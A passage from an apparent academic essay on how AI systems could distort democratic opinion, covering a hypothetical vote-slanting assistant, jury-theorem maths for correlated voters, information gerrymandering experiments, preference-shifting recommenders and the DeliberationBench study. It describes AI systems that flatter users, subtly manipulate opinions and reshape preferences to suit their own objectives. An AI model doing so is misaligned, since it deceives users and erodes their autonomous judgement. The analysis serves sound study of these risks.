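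By Benn and Lazar's reasoning, warning the public that AI is manipulating voters is harmful even if the warning is true, because it leads people to think their neighbours may be under someone's control. Experiments on misinformation suggest this worry is justified. In 2024 Emma Hoes and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation all made people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong less likely to believe true claims as well as false ones.

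People may also distrust the wrong chatbot. According to a 2025 study that Enríquez and colleagues cite, people who talked to a chatbot that flattered their political views became more extreme and more certain, and thought the chatbot was unbiased. They thought a chatbot that disagreed with them was biased, although the two were equally slanted in opposite directions. A general warning about biased AI could therefore make people trust the flattering chatbot more and the disagreeing one less.

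Researchers should still report manipulation. Citizens who are never told about a real campaign cannot defend themselves against it, and if they find out later, they will trust the next warning less. But people can act on a report that names an assistant, describes its political lean and estimates how many votes it changed, and such a report may even reassure them, whereas a report that democracy has been hacked mostly encourages distrust among citizens.

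### The realist objection

All of these arguments assume that there is some public deliberation to damage. In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), the political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argue that most citizens have never come close to the ideal of public deliberation. They think people vote mainly according to their social identities and party loyalties, and often adopt their party's policies after choosing the party. They also argue that voters punish governments for events that no government controls. Their most famous example is a fall in President Woodrow Wilson's vote in New Jersey beach towns after shark attacks in 1916, though other researchers dispute that the attacks had any effect. If this is how elections work, a slightly slanted assistant does little damage, because it only replaces one set of poor reasons with another.

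Habermas accepts that public debate was already far from satisfactory before digital media, and that decades of research on voters and campaigns have given us a realistic picture of it. He replies that the ideal of public deliberation is part of how democracy actually works. Voters have to assume that their votes count equally and that the result will influence what the government does, and most keep assuming this even when they know how campaigns operate. When the assumption fails badly enough, they stop treating elections as binding, which is part of how Habermas explains the storming of the US Capitol in 2021. So even where debate is poor, manipulation can still damage the assumptions that voting depends on.

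This reply shows that citizens need to believe that democracy roughly works, but not that their debates give them good grounds for believing it. A realist could say that people would be just as loyal to elections they saw as a fair contest between parties, even without any deliberation.

Cohen defends the ideal procedure differently, since he never offered it as a description. Critics object that deliberation only serves the powerful in an unequal society. *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, discusses his reply that these critics confuse the conditions that make deliberation possible with deliberation itself. The blogger concludes that deliberation should build on changes in who holds power and cannot replace them. Such an ideal can be useful even when no society meets it, because people can use it to judge which of two bad debates is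 worse.

Christiano poses the hardest challenge to the realists because he starts from a similar picture of voters. He agrees that most people know little about politics and rely on shortcuts such as party loyalty, which can serve them quite well. A worker who always votes for the labour party does not need to understand trade policy if the party looks after her interests. But when someone tampers with these shortcuts, the people who depend on them have more to lose than experts do.

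The realists are still right that the loss is limited. Even if the assistant had been perfectly balanced, many of its users would have voted with their usual party, and others would have relied on a half-remembered headline. The company has made a mediocre discussion somewhat worse rather than replacing ten million carefully considered opinions with its own. The extent of the damage depends on how many voters had no party line to follow and nobody else to ask.

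### AI that helps people deliberate

Public debate may never have been very good, and AI might also improve it. Enríquez and colleagues cite evidence that people who take part in organised deliberation learn more about the issues and become less hostile to opponents, but a citizens' assembly usually has only 50 to 200 members. They think AI could extend these benefits to many more people by translating, summarising thousands of comments and moderating discussions cheaply.

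The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, a language model that researchers at Google DeepMind built to mediate between people who disagree. Participants write down their opinions, the model drafts a group statement, and the participants criticise it so that the model can revise it. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) summarises the results. The model was better than human mediators at finding common ground, participants preferred the revised statements, and groups were less divided afterwards. The researchers found similar shifts in a representative sample of the British public. The first drafts gave majority and minority opinions roughly fair weight, but the revised statements gave minority opinions too much.

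Other systems leave the writing to people. In one experiment that Enríquez and colleagues describe, AI suggested more considerate wording during political arguments, and people understood each other better without changing their positions on policy. In another, by Enríquez, a chatbot only asked people to explain their own arguments, rather than trying to persuade them. They became less extreme, apparently because they had thought about other perspectives, and felt as much in control as participants in the other conditions.

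AI might also help with the inequality that worries Christiano. Public debate favours people who already know the right vocabulary, and Sharoff's chapter *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) looks at how language models could simplify official language and help people turn their own experience into an argument. But people have to be willing to use such tools. In a study the chapter reports, 1,850 Germans judged possible uses of AI in deliberation and were less willing to join a discussion if AI would help run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. However, they judged only descriptions and had not seen what the systems could produce.

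Enríquez and colleagues report that parts of AI-assisted deliberation have worked in carefully designed settings, but they do not claim that it works reliably elsewhere. Models tend to agree with their users, carry political and cultural biases, and may weaken people's ability to think for themselves if the models do too much of the work. AI summaries of large discussions also tend to leave out minority views, whereas the Habermas Machine's revised statements included them. A minority could therefore gain or lose influence depending on which system the organisers choose.

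Some methods for improving deliberation are similar to the manipulation they are meant to counter. In a 2025 study, people felt better represented and thought a discussion was fairer when they saw comments like their own first and then gradually saw opposing ones. Enríquez and colleagues suggest that AI could arrange discussions to use such effects. This order may help people understand unfamiliar views, in which case it supports their reasoning. But if it mainly makes them feel that the process is fair, it is influence through presentation, like the customs-union assistant's. Organisers would need to check whether participants had understood more, not just whether they were more satisfied.

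In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) think language models should be kept well away from formal democratic decisions. Some parts of the democratic process are valuable in themselves, so automating them defeats the purpose, and people who disagree deeply and have unequal power need fair and transparent procedures. A model that predicted how everyone would vote on the customs union might get the result right, but the citizens would not have decided anything. Lazar and Manuali are more hopeful about using them in the informal public sphere, where people look for information, form groups and hold their leaders to account.

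Their line would keep AI out of the polling station and the parliamentary vote, but it would not exclude the customs-union assistant, which works only in the informal public sphere. The people who run a helpful mediator have much the same opportunity as the company. Whoever adjusts the model that drafts a group's common statement can tilt the statement slightly towards one side, and the participants may approve it because it sounds like something they agreed on together.

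## How a shared influence weakens the judgement of a majority

A public that debates badly may still vote well, because its members' mistakes can cancel out. If some voters overrate a customs union and others underrate it for unrelated reasons, the people who judge it correctly can decide the vote. Some philosophers defend democracy partly on this ground. The defence is much weaker if one influence leads many people into the same mistake.

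### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the basic result in 1785. His jury theorem is about a majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that each voter has the same probability *p* of choosing correctly, that *p* is more than one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of each other, like separate tosses of a slightly biased coin. For an odd number of voters *n*, the probability that the majority is right is

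*P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n*

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of *n*, so each term is the probability that exactly *k* voters are right. If three voters each have a 60% chance of being right, there is a 21.6% chance that all three are right and a 43.2% chance that exactly two are. The majority therefore has a 64.8% chance of being right, which is higher than any single voter's.

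When voters are right more often than wrong, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right, because the expected surplus of correct votes grows faster than the effect of chance. If each voter is right 52% of the time, 1,001 voters should cast about 20 more correct votes than they need for a tie, while chance typically moves the total by about 16. With 10,001 voters, the expected surplus is 200, and chance moves the total by only about 50. A larger group is also more likely to reach the wrong answer if its voters are wrong slightly more often than right.

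| Number of voters | Majority is right if each voter is right 52% of the time | Majority is right if each voter is right 49% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 49% |
| 101 | 66% | 42% |
| 1,001 | 90% | 26% |
| 10,001 | Nearly 100% | 2% |

An influence that makes each person three percentage points less reliable can therefore turn a large crowd from an excellent judge into a terrible one, but only if it moves each person's reliability from above 50% to below it. A fall from 58% to 55% would make almost no difference to the accuracy of a majority vote among 10,001 people.

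The customs-union assistant changes 0.25% of all votes. Suppose joining is a mistake, and the 10 million voters would otherwise be right 50.1% of the time on average. By Condorcet's reasoning, they would almost certainly reject it. The assistant's lean lowers that average to 49.85%, so they would almost certainly accept it. If the average had started at 52%, the lean would have made no practical difference to the result.

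### One source, many voters

These near-certainties are hard to believe, mainly because real voters are not independent. A secret ballot stops people from copying each other in the polling booth, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, their votes will still be correlated if they have common causes, such as the same evidence or the same way of thinking about the question. If a witness lies convincingly, most of the jury will be misled, and adding more jurors who heard the same witness does not help much.

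In one simple model, each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability. Suppose 10,001 voters each copy an AI assistant's view 10% of the time, and otherwise use their own judgement, which is right 52% of the time. The assistant is right 60% of the time. When it is right, each voter has a 56.8% chance of being right, so the majority is almost certainly right. When it is wrong, each voter's chance of being right is 46.8%, so the majority is almost certainly wrong.

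The majority is now right only 60% of the time, whereas without the assistant it would nearly always have been right. Each voter's average chance of being right still rises slightly, from 52% to 52.8%, so it makes sense for each of them to consult the assistant. But together they become about as reliable as 20 independent voters. If each voter copies the assistant even slightly more than about 4% of the time, the majority in a large enough electorate will usually be wrong whenever the assistant is.

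Nobody in this example manipulates anyone, and the assistant may be answering as accurately as it can. The loss still falls on everybody who has to live with the result, including people who never use the assistant. This gives some support to the unjust-arrangement claim, according to which relying on one company is objectionable even when the company behaves well. A manipulator who controlled the assistant could do more damage, because he could choose which questions it got wrong.

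Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann have proved a version of the theorem that allows for common causes. They assume only that circumstances help voters more often than mislead them. Larger groups are still more reliable in this version, but their reliability levels off at roughly the probability that the shared circumstances point towards the truth, which is 60% in the example.

### When estimates converge

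A shared influence has a similar effect when people estimate a number and take the average. If any two people's errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the average of *n* estimates is only as precise as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.01, the average of 10 million estimates is about as precise as the average of 100 independent ones.

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested what happens when people see each other's estimates. In Zurich, 144 students in groups of 12 answered six factual questions, such as how many murders there were in Switzerland in 2006. They estimated each answer five times and earned money for accuracy. For some questions, they saw the group's average or everyone's estimates between rounds. Their estimates then became much more alike and the students grew more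 confident, but the group's error did not fall significantly. The correct answer tended to end up near the edge of the group's range, so the agreement would have misled an outsider who took it as a sign of accuracy.

The members of a group can each become more accurate without their average becoming more accurate, because the squared error of the average equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose the right answer is 100 and two people guess 80 and 110. Their squared errors are 400 and 100, which average 250, but their average guess is 95, with a squared error of only 25. If they discuss their guesses and both settle on 95, their average squared error falls from 250 to 25, but the squared error of their average guess is still 25.

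Voters may also feel more confident than they should be. Enríquez and colleagues describe "correlation neglect", in which people treat related sources as independent. A voter who hears the same argument from three friends may count it three times, even if all three got it from the same assistant.

Other researchers have found influence more helpful. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) cites earlier work in which people's estimates improved after they saw statistics or arguments from others. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the effect depends on people's first guesses. When a few people guess far too high, they distort the average, and giving one person extra influence can improve it. This probably matters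 less in a referendum, where no single vote can distort the result the way an extreme guess distorts an average. In their model, the influential person is also a random member of the crowd, unlike the owner of a popular assistant.

Software can help keep opinions varied. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute reports an experiment in which groups of 16 people forecast events such as whether the United States would rejoin the Paris climate agreement by a certain date. Discussion made the groups less accurate on average when the same people saw each other's forecasts throughout, but more accurate when an algorithm kept showing people in the middle the views of people at the extremes.

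### Information gerrymandering

Voters also take cues from each other, so someone who controls whose opinions they see can bias the result without telling them anything false. Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues studied this in *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions* (2019), using a voting game with 2,520 online participants. Each game had 24 players, including any bots, split equally between two parties. For four minutes, players could change how they intended to vote while watching a live poll of some of the others. If one party ended with more than 60% of the vote, its members won a prize and the losers got a quarter as much. Otherwise nobody got anything. Players who seemed to be losing therefore had a reason to vote for the other party, and about half did, according to MIT News' *How "information gerrymandering" influences voters*.

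In the fair version, every player's poll showed three people from each party. In the gerrymandered version, all players still appeared in the same number of polls, but the researchers arranged the polls to favour one side. For example, yellow could have four of the six places in 16 polls and only one in the other eight. Each party would fill 72 places in total, but yellow would seem to be ahead in two-thirds of the polls.

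The favoured party won 57% of the vote on average, and as much as 67%, compared with about half in the fair version. Six bots that never changed their votes gave one party an average of 53%. When the researchers surrounded both parties' members with allies, neither side gained, but the share of games that produced a winner fell from 55% to 15%. In simulations of larger networks, a party could win a majority against an opponent twice its size.

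The game probably exaggerates the effect on real elections. Its players had no real attachment to yellow or purple and lost money if nobody won, whereas few committed socialists vote conservative because the conservatives are ahead. The game also had no correct answer, so Stewart and colleagues measured how far the vote departed from the parties' equal size, not whether the players judged badly. But the bias came entirely from whose voting intentions each player saw. A regulator who checked every poll for false statements, or that every player was equally visible, would have found nothing wrong.

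### Do language models make people more alike?

The damage an assistant does to a majority's judgement depends on how far it makes its users' opinions agree. Most of the evidence so far is about writing and taste. In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) argue that language models tend to produce common phrases, views and ways of reasoning, which users then absorb and pass on. They fear that this will make groups worse at solving problems.

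According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Sourati and other colleagues later analysed more than 880,000 texts and found that language models made writing styles more similar without changing the overall meaning. That would be reassuring for majority judgement, since people who write in similar styles can still vote independently.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found that revision by language models also changes a text's meaning. They had three companies' models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT existed. The students' own revisions had been fairly small and had gone in various directions, whereas all three models made larger changes in much the same direction. One student had written that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks. A model asked to correct only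 the grammar wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

In a separate experiment, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use a chatbot. Those who let it write much of the text were nearly 70% more likely to end up with a neutral essay. But they had chosen to rely on it, so they may have already cared less about the question. A neutral essay also does not show that its author has become neutral. There is some evidence that writing with AI changes opinions too. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which biased autocomplete suggestions shifted users' attitudes, often without their noticing.

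Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, studied what happens when AI chooses for people. In their first study, a model picked between pairs of Facebook pages that 1,000 users already followed. It tended to pick the more popular page, but the effect was small, and even smaller when the model had a profile of the user. In the second study, 348 people chose films, books and podcasts. A model with no information about them chose much more conventionally than they did, while a personalised one chose less conventionally but kept each person to a narrower range.

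The second study also found that participants who made their own choices from lists the AI had sorted chose about as variedly as those given lists in random order. The customs-union assistant works partly through the order of its arguments, so this is reassuring but weak evidence that such an influence leaves people's differences mostly intact. It is weak because people know what films they like, while many have no settled view on customs unions. None of these studies measured whether people who use the same assistant make the same political mistakes, which is what matters for the jury theorem.

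### Questions without a correct answer

Dietrich and Spiekermann write in *Jury Theorems* that the main metaphysical assumption behind such theorems is that one option is objectively correct. Many political questions may have no correct answer. Whether the customs union would lower food prices has one, but whether cheaper food is worth the loss of some sheep farms may not. If there is no correct answer, a shared influence cannot make the majority less likely to find it, so any complaint about the influence has to rest on something else, such as fairness.

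The theorem can still apply if each voter is judging what is best for herself. The sheep farmer who votes against joining and the car worker who votes for it may then both be correct, and a majority vote will tend to serve the interests of most people. A shared influence can prevent this by leading people to misjudge their own interests. This use of the theorem does not cover voters who care more about their country's independence than about their income, unless there is a fact about how much independence is worth.

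### Good sources and many sources

A shared source can also improve a majority's judgement. Suppose the 10,001 voters are individually right only 49% of the time, and each copies an assistant 10% of the time, as before, but the assistant is right 90% of the time. The majority is right about 2% of the time without the assistant and about 90% of the time with it. Public deliberation involves the same trade-off, since it gives people more evidence in common but usually makes each of them better informed. On technical questions where most voters are badly informed, relying on one accurate assistant could be a great improvement.

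Voters have long read the same newspapers and watched the same broadcasts, and the Knight First Amendment Institute essay notes that media institutions often promoted the interests of their political and financial backers. Voters have never been independent in the way Condorcet assumed, so it would be unfair to blame AI for all of their lack of independence today.

AI could change the number of sources that voters rely on. Suppose the voters who are right 52% of the time on their own have ten independent newspapers instead of one assistant. Each newspaper is right 60% of the time, and each voter copies any given one 1% of the time. Voters still copy somebody 10% of the time, and each is still right 52.8% of the time on average. But the newspapers rarely all make the same mistake, so the majority is right about 95% of the time instead of 60%. This benefit depends on the newspapers being independent,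 because if all ten print the same agency report, voters effectively have one source again.

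## Which unmanipulated opinion to compare with

The customs-union company changed 25,000 votes compared with a referendum in which its assistant's answers had no lean. To show that it steered the public away from its own will, someone would also need to know what the public would otherwise have willed. Suppose 48% of voters favoured joining when the campaign began, and 51% vote for it. The figure would have been 52% if the assistant's users had instead read the newspapers, which lean even further towards joining, and 45% if everybody had spent a week studying the treaty. The public has moved towards joining compared with opinion at the start, but the assistant has held it back compared with a newspaper-reading public. In this case, even the direction of the distortion depends on the *baseline*, the state of opinion with which someone compares a suspected manipulation.

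### Wants that somebody created

Preferences are *endogenous* if they form partly through the political or market process that is supposed to respond to them. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), the economist Joseph Schumpeter thought most opinion about policy was endogenous. The classical doctrine of democracy, as he called it, assumes that the people hold definite views and elect representatives to carry them out. Schumpeter replied that politicians use advertisers' methods, such as constant repetition and pleasant associations, and that they mostly respond to a "manufactured will" of their own making. He instead saw democracy as a competition between leaders for votes.

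If Schumpeter was right, the company only did what every party does. But he contrasts the manufactured will with a genuine one, and he needs some idea of a genuine will to know that it is missing.

Economists had a similar argument about shopping. In *The Dependence Effect*, Galbraith (1958) doubted that rich countries should work so hard to make more goods when the makers also create the demand for them. He imagined a man who wakes each morning to demons that give him a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. We should help him get these things if the demons came on their own, but he might do better to have fewer demons if he raised them himself and they get worse whenever he tries to satisfy them. Econlib's *John Kenneth Galbraith* quotes his conclusion that "One cannot defend production as satisfying wants if that production creates the wants." *Large Language Models Should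 Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes an AI version of this problem called "preference laundering", in which a system appears to serve its user's wishes while gradually changing them to suit its own objectives.

In *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961), Friedrich Hayek replied to Galbraith that people learn to want nearly everything, apart from food, shelter and sex, from seeing what others enjoy. Nobody would want to read Jane Austen if nobody had ever written a novel, but that does not make literature unimportant. Hayek conceded that Galbraith would have a point if a producer could deliberately determine what people want, but he thought no producer could, because each has many rivals and consumers learn more from each other than from any one firm.

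Hayek's reply partly applies to politics too, since an opinion is not suspect merely because a voter got it from somebody else. But his two safeguards are weaker against the assistant. A user who asks it a private question does not hear a rival's answer at the same time, and if her neighbours also use it, their example may reinforce its lean. Still, an assistant that changes one vote in a hundred does not come close to determining what its users want.

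Some preferences adjust to circumstances without anyone planning it. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed *adaptive preferences*, which people unconsciously fit to what they can get, like the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Sunstein argued in "Preferences and Politics" (1991) that laws and existing options also shape what people want, so a government that simply follows preferences may be following the effects of its own earlier decisions. For example, if trade barriers have always kept sheep farmers out of foreign markets, the farmers may say they have no interest in exporting. An assistant that leaves this opinion alone does not manipulate them, but the opinion does not reliably show what they would want if they could export.

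### Opinions that depend on the question

Bartels (2003), in *Is “Popular Rule” Possible?*, argues that citizens have "attitudes but not preferences". They have values and beliefs, but these are too incomplete and inconsistent to settle what they want on a particular policy, so their answers depend on how the question is framed. In American surveys in the mid-1980s, 20–25% of people said the country spent too little on "welfare", while 63–65% said so of "assistance to the poor".

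In a 1950 study, 36% of Americans would have let Communist reporters work in the United States. The figure was 73% when interviewers first asked whether a Communist country should admit American reporters. Bartels suspects that most observers would prefer the second result, because those respondents had considered fairness between countries, which people find relevant once somebody mentions it. But other considerations may also be relevant, and no survey can mention them all. In the welfare example, neither wording adds a consideration, and he sees no way to tell which answer is the public's true opinion.

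Referendums have the same problem. In 1997 Houston's city council replaced a proposed question about banning discrimination and "preferential treatment" with one about banning affirmative action in city contracts and hiring, which had the same legal effect. Voters rejected the ban by 55% to 45%, although polls had suggested they would accept the original version.

In experiments that James Druckman published in 2004, the effects of framing shrank or disappeared when people heard the opposite frame or talked to others who had. This supports judging an opinion partly by whether people heard both sides. But Druckman and Dennis Chong later found that people who hear competing frames tend to follow the one that seems stronger to them, which may not be the better argument.

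Disch (2011) argues in *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation* that such findings look bad for democracy only if we expect representatives to follow preferences that citizens formed without them. She thinks representatives help create the constituencies they speak for. People who keep sheep and live far from a hospital may not think of themselves as "rural voters" until a party appeals to them as such. So Disch cannot identify manipulation by asking whether an opinion existed before representatives got involved. She judges representation by its *reflexivity*, which is roughly how far the political system as a whole encourages people to question and reject what others claim on their behalf.

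### Opinion before the influence, or without it

The simplest baseline is what people thought before the influence began. This works for a voter with a settled view, but many voters have never thought about customs unions, and earlier campaigns have already shaped the views of the rest. This baseline also counts a change of opinion as a distortion even when a good argument caused it. If an official reveals a week before the vote that the customs union is nearly bankrupt, the people who change their minds are responding to a reason.

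A better baseline is what people would have thought without the influence, which experiments can estimate with a comparison group. But researchers still have to decide what that group gets, because the assistant's users might otherwise read newspapers, ask a rival assistant or not look for an answer.

Computer scientists have tried to define this baseline precisely for recommender systems, the software that chooses what appears in a feed. A recommender designed to maximise engagement has an incentive to change its users' tastes, because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed comparing the changes a recommender causes with "natural preference shifts". Ideally, these are the changes in taste someone would undergo if they could take in everything available and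 choose freely from it. Since nobody can do that, the researchers approximated them with a recommender that picks items at random.

They tested the idea on simulated users. A recommender trained only for long-term engagement drove users' tastes into one small region. They then trained another that also got credit for items that would suit users' initial tastes and their natural ones. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28 on the simulation's scale, but the total score on all three measures rose from 6.33 to 16.05. The researchers concede that real people may behave differently.

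The random recommender also changed tastes, in roughly the opposite direction from the recommender optimised for engagement, so a "natural" shift can still be large. It also isn't necessarily neutral. If four-fifths of all articles about the customs union favour joining, a feed that picks articles at random will too.

In a follow-up, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compared eight ways of choosing which of a person's changing preferences an AI system should serve, and found faults in all of them. In one example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but if a recommender shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. The first recommendation is worth −100 points to him, and each later one +100.

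A system that adds up Bob's satisfaction at each moment will turn him into a conspiracy theorist if it has at least three turns. A system that serves his initial preferences will leave him alone, but if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, it would keep him one even if he later came to his senses. A system that serves the preferences he would naturally have developed cannot help him develop better ones. The most cautious rule permits only what every possible version of Bob would consider at least as good as doing nothing, but the two versions of Bob disagree so completely that the system may do nothing at all.

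Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, leave the choice of baseline open and limit how far a system may move someone away from it:

*Σ d(θₜ with the system, θₜ under the baseline) ≤ B*

Here *θₜ* is the person's expected preferences at time *t*, *d* is the distance between two sets of preferences, and *B* is the total influence allowed. A second limit caps the distance between the two sets at any one time. The baseline could be minimal intervention or, for educational software, a human tutor. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline is not enough when someone's existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction, because protecting her agency may require changing those preferences.

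Their limit applies to each person separately, so it can miss stochastic manipulation. A limit loose enough to allow ordinary conversation would probably also allow the customs-union assistant's slight effect on each user, no matter how many votes the assistant changed in total.

### Opinion with full information, or with a known history

Another possible comparison is with what voters would think if they knew all the relevant facts. In a 1996 paper on six American presidential elections, Bartels used the votes of well-informed people to estimate how otherwise similar people would have voted with more information. He found that incumbent presidents did almost five percentage points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate. By this standard, ordinary ignorance distorts elections far more than the customs-union assistant, which changes a quarter of one percent of the votes.

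But somebody has to choose which facts to give voters and in what order, and the assistant's influence comes from choices like these. Facts also cannot settle the parts of the question that have no correct answer. A company could also predict what informed voters would choose and slant its answers that way. Judged against this baseline, the company would have brought public opinion closer to the public's will, even though it had manipulated the voters it won over.

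Perhaps, then, a voter should ask whether she would keep her opinion if she knew how she came to hold it. John Christman's account of alienation suggests a test like this, and Kanwal and Tran propose a related one called *reflective endorsement*. A system passes their test if the person, looking back with her final preferences, would not much prefer things to have gone differently. But the influence may have changed the person who is judging. Once Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, he is glad that the recommender converted him. Carroll and colleagues warn that serving only a person's final preferences gives a system "carte blanche" to influence them.

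Innocent influences can also fail the test. A woman who learns that she supports free trade mostly because she admired a teacher may feel uneasy, though the teacher did nothing wrong. In the referendum, nobody knows which 25,000 users changed sides because of the lean. The company could tell all 2.5 million how the assistant arranged its arguments and ask whether they stand by their votes. Most would say yes, since the lean did not change their votes. Many of the 25,000 would probably say yes too, because every argument they read was true.

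### Deliberative polling as a standard

One could describe a fair way of forming opinions and accept whatever opinions it produces, instead of reconstructing an opinion. *Deliberative polling*, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, tries to do this in practice by finding out what the public would think about an issue with enough time and resources to consider it properly. The organisers poll a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and poll them again after they have discussed the issue in small groups and questioned experts who disagree with each other. Average opinions often change substantially, and participants end up knowing more.

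Hewitt and colleagues built DeliberationBench to compare these changes with the influence of AI models. They took 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, each with between 393 and 962 participants. Three of the polls, from the *America in One Room* series, covered taxes and benefits, climate and energy, and voting reform. The fourth, the Meta Community Forum, was about how AI chatbots should behave.

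The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans online and assigned each one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters were to discuss some of the proposals with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel. The policy discussions took about ten minutes. The models had no instructions to persuade anyone. Participants rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

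About 44% of the people who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Individual ratings moved up or down by an average of 0.94 points on the *America in One Room* proposals and 1.30 points on the chatbot proposals. For both sets of proposals, the changes in average opinion had a statistically significant positive correlation with those in the deliberative polls. The researchers found no such correlation among people who had talked about travel, which suggests that discussing policy, rather than merely using a chatbot, produced the correlation.

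However, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican hardly changed after the AI conversations (+0.03 points), whereas it shrank by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls. Individual opinions, which deliberation had brought closer together, became slightly more spread out after the AI conversations, though this change was not significantly different from that in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear more than human opponents would have, but their analysis does not confirm this.

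The six models' effects on opinion did not differ significantly overall. They seemed to differ on one topic, emissions targets, but the difference was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. Participants noticed differences in quality, and rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most measures.

The similarity is only partly reassuring. No model stood out for producing propaganda, but if all six share a bias, comparing them will not reveal it, and users cannot avoid it by switching among them.

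### What agreement on average can show

A correlation shows whether two sets of changes rise and fall together, so it can miss a constant lean in one of them. Suppose three proposals all call for more government action. Deliberation changes average support for them by +1.0, +0.4 and −0.2 points, and an AI model changes it by +1.5, +0.9 and +0.3. The correlation is perfect, yet the model has pushed people half a point further towards government action every time, and on the last proposal it has moved them in the opposite direction from deliberation. The customs-union company needs the model to lean on only one proposal, and a lean on one of 65 would also be hard to detect from the correlation.

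An average also doesn't show whose opinions changed. Suppose a group has equal numbers of Democrats, who rate a proposal at 8, and Republicans, who rate it at 4. If deliberation moves them to 7.5 and 5.5, the average rises from 6 to 6.5 and the gap halves. If an AI model moves them to 9 and 4, the average rises by the same amount but the gap grows. Someone who values deliberation because it helps opponents understand each other would see these as very different results.

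Hewitt and colleagues call their benchmark procedural because it does not favour a side in advance, but it compares results. They acknowledge that AI models may produce the same shifts in opinion as deliberation by different means. If a deliberative poll would move people towards joining the customs union, an assistant that manipulated them in that direction could score well, while one that gave them better information than the poll's organisers did could score badly. For such reasons, the researchers advise against training models to match the polls. They recommend investigating large differences one at a time and are especially concerned about those that would benefit the company that made the model.

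Deliberative polls have their own problems as a standard. Experts choose what the briefing materials cover, and if they share assumptions with the people who wrote most of a model's training text, the polls and the model could agree because they are biased in the same way. Polls also go out of date, which is why Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration. Their participants were all American, and they note that other traditions may have different ideas about which influences are desirable. Bartels doubts that "a few days of democracy camp" would reconcile people's attitudes to "welfare" and "assistance to the poor". He adds that in New England towns, whose meetings are often held up as a model of deliberation, informal networks apparently settle many important decisions before the meeting.

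DeliberationBench is therefore fairly good evidence that ordinary conversations with these 2025 models did not generally move Americans away from the opinions they would have reached through informed discussion. It is much weaker evidence that the models did not manipulate anyone.

### A lost will or an unfair process

A stricter proceduralist would examine the process itself, asking whether the assistant's users saw the main objections in equally vivid prose, and whether opponents could find out what it was telling people and reply. She can answer these questions without knowing what the public would otherwise have thought. Similarly, a court that learns somebody bribed a juror can order a new trial without working out what an honest jury would have decided.

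This makes the case against the company easier to prove, but it also changes the complaint. The critics first said that the company led the public away from its will, and now say that it interfered unfairly while the public was forming one. The new complaint relies on a duty not to interfere with how citizens form their views, rather than a duty not to distort the result, so the critics no longer need an undistorted result for comparison. People still have to agree on what counts as interference.

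Experiments can still measure the company's influence. They could show that 25,000 more people vote to join when the assistant opens with the case for joining than when it presents the arguments in random order. But this would not show that the votes under random order are the public's real opinion. To accuse the company on the basis of this result, the critics also have to argue that random order is fairer.

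Appealing to a fair process therefore replaces the claim of collective manipulation, at least in its strong form, more than it supports it. If the critics cannot say what the public would have decided, they have no grounds for reversing the result, though they can still ask for another vote under better conditions. They also need a separate argument that the company *manipulated* anyone, since a process can be unfair just because one side cannot afford to reply. But they no longer have to prove Schumpeter wrong, because even if campaigns manufacture the public's will, it still matters whether their opponents get a fair chance to take part.

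## Steering a population when nobody intends it

The company in the customs-union example may not care whether the country joins. Its assistant could lean toward one side because the company trained it to please users, just as a social media feed can lean toward one side because the platform wants people to keep scrolling. If nobody chose the direction, it is harder to say who has wronged the public, or whether anyone has.

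### How a feed drifts

Engineers train a feed to raise a number, called its *objective*, which usually measures engagement. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet or spend at least two minutes on it. Such an objective doesn't include politics, but the feed will still favor one political side if that side's posts attract slightly more engagement.

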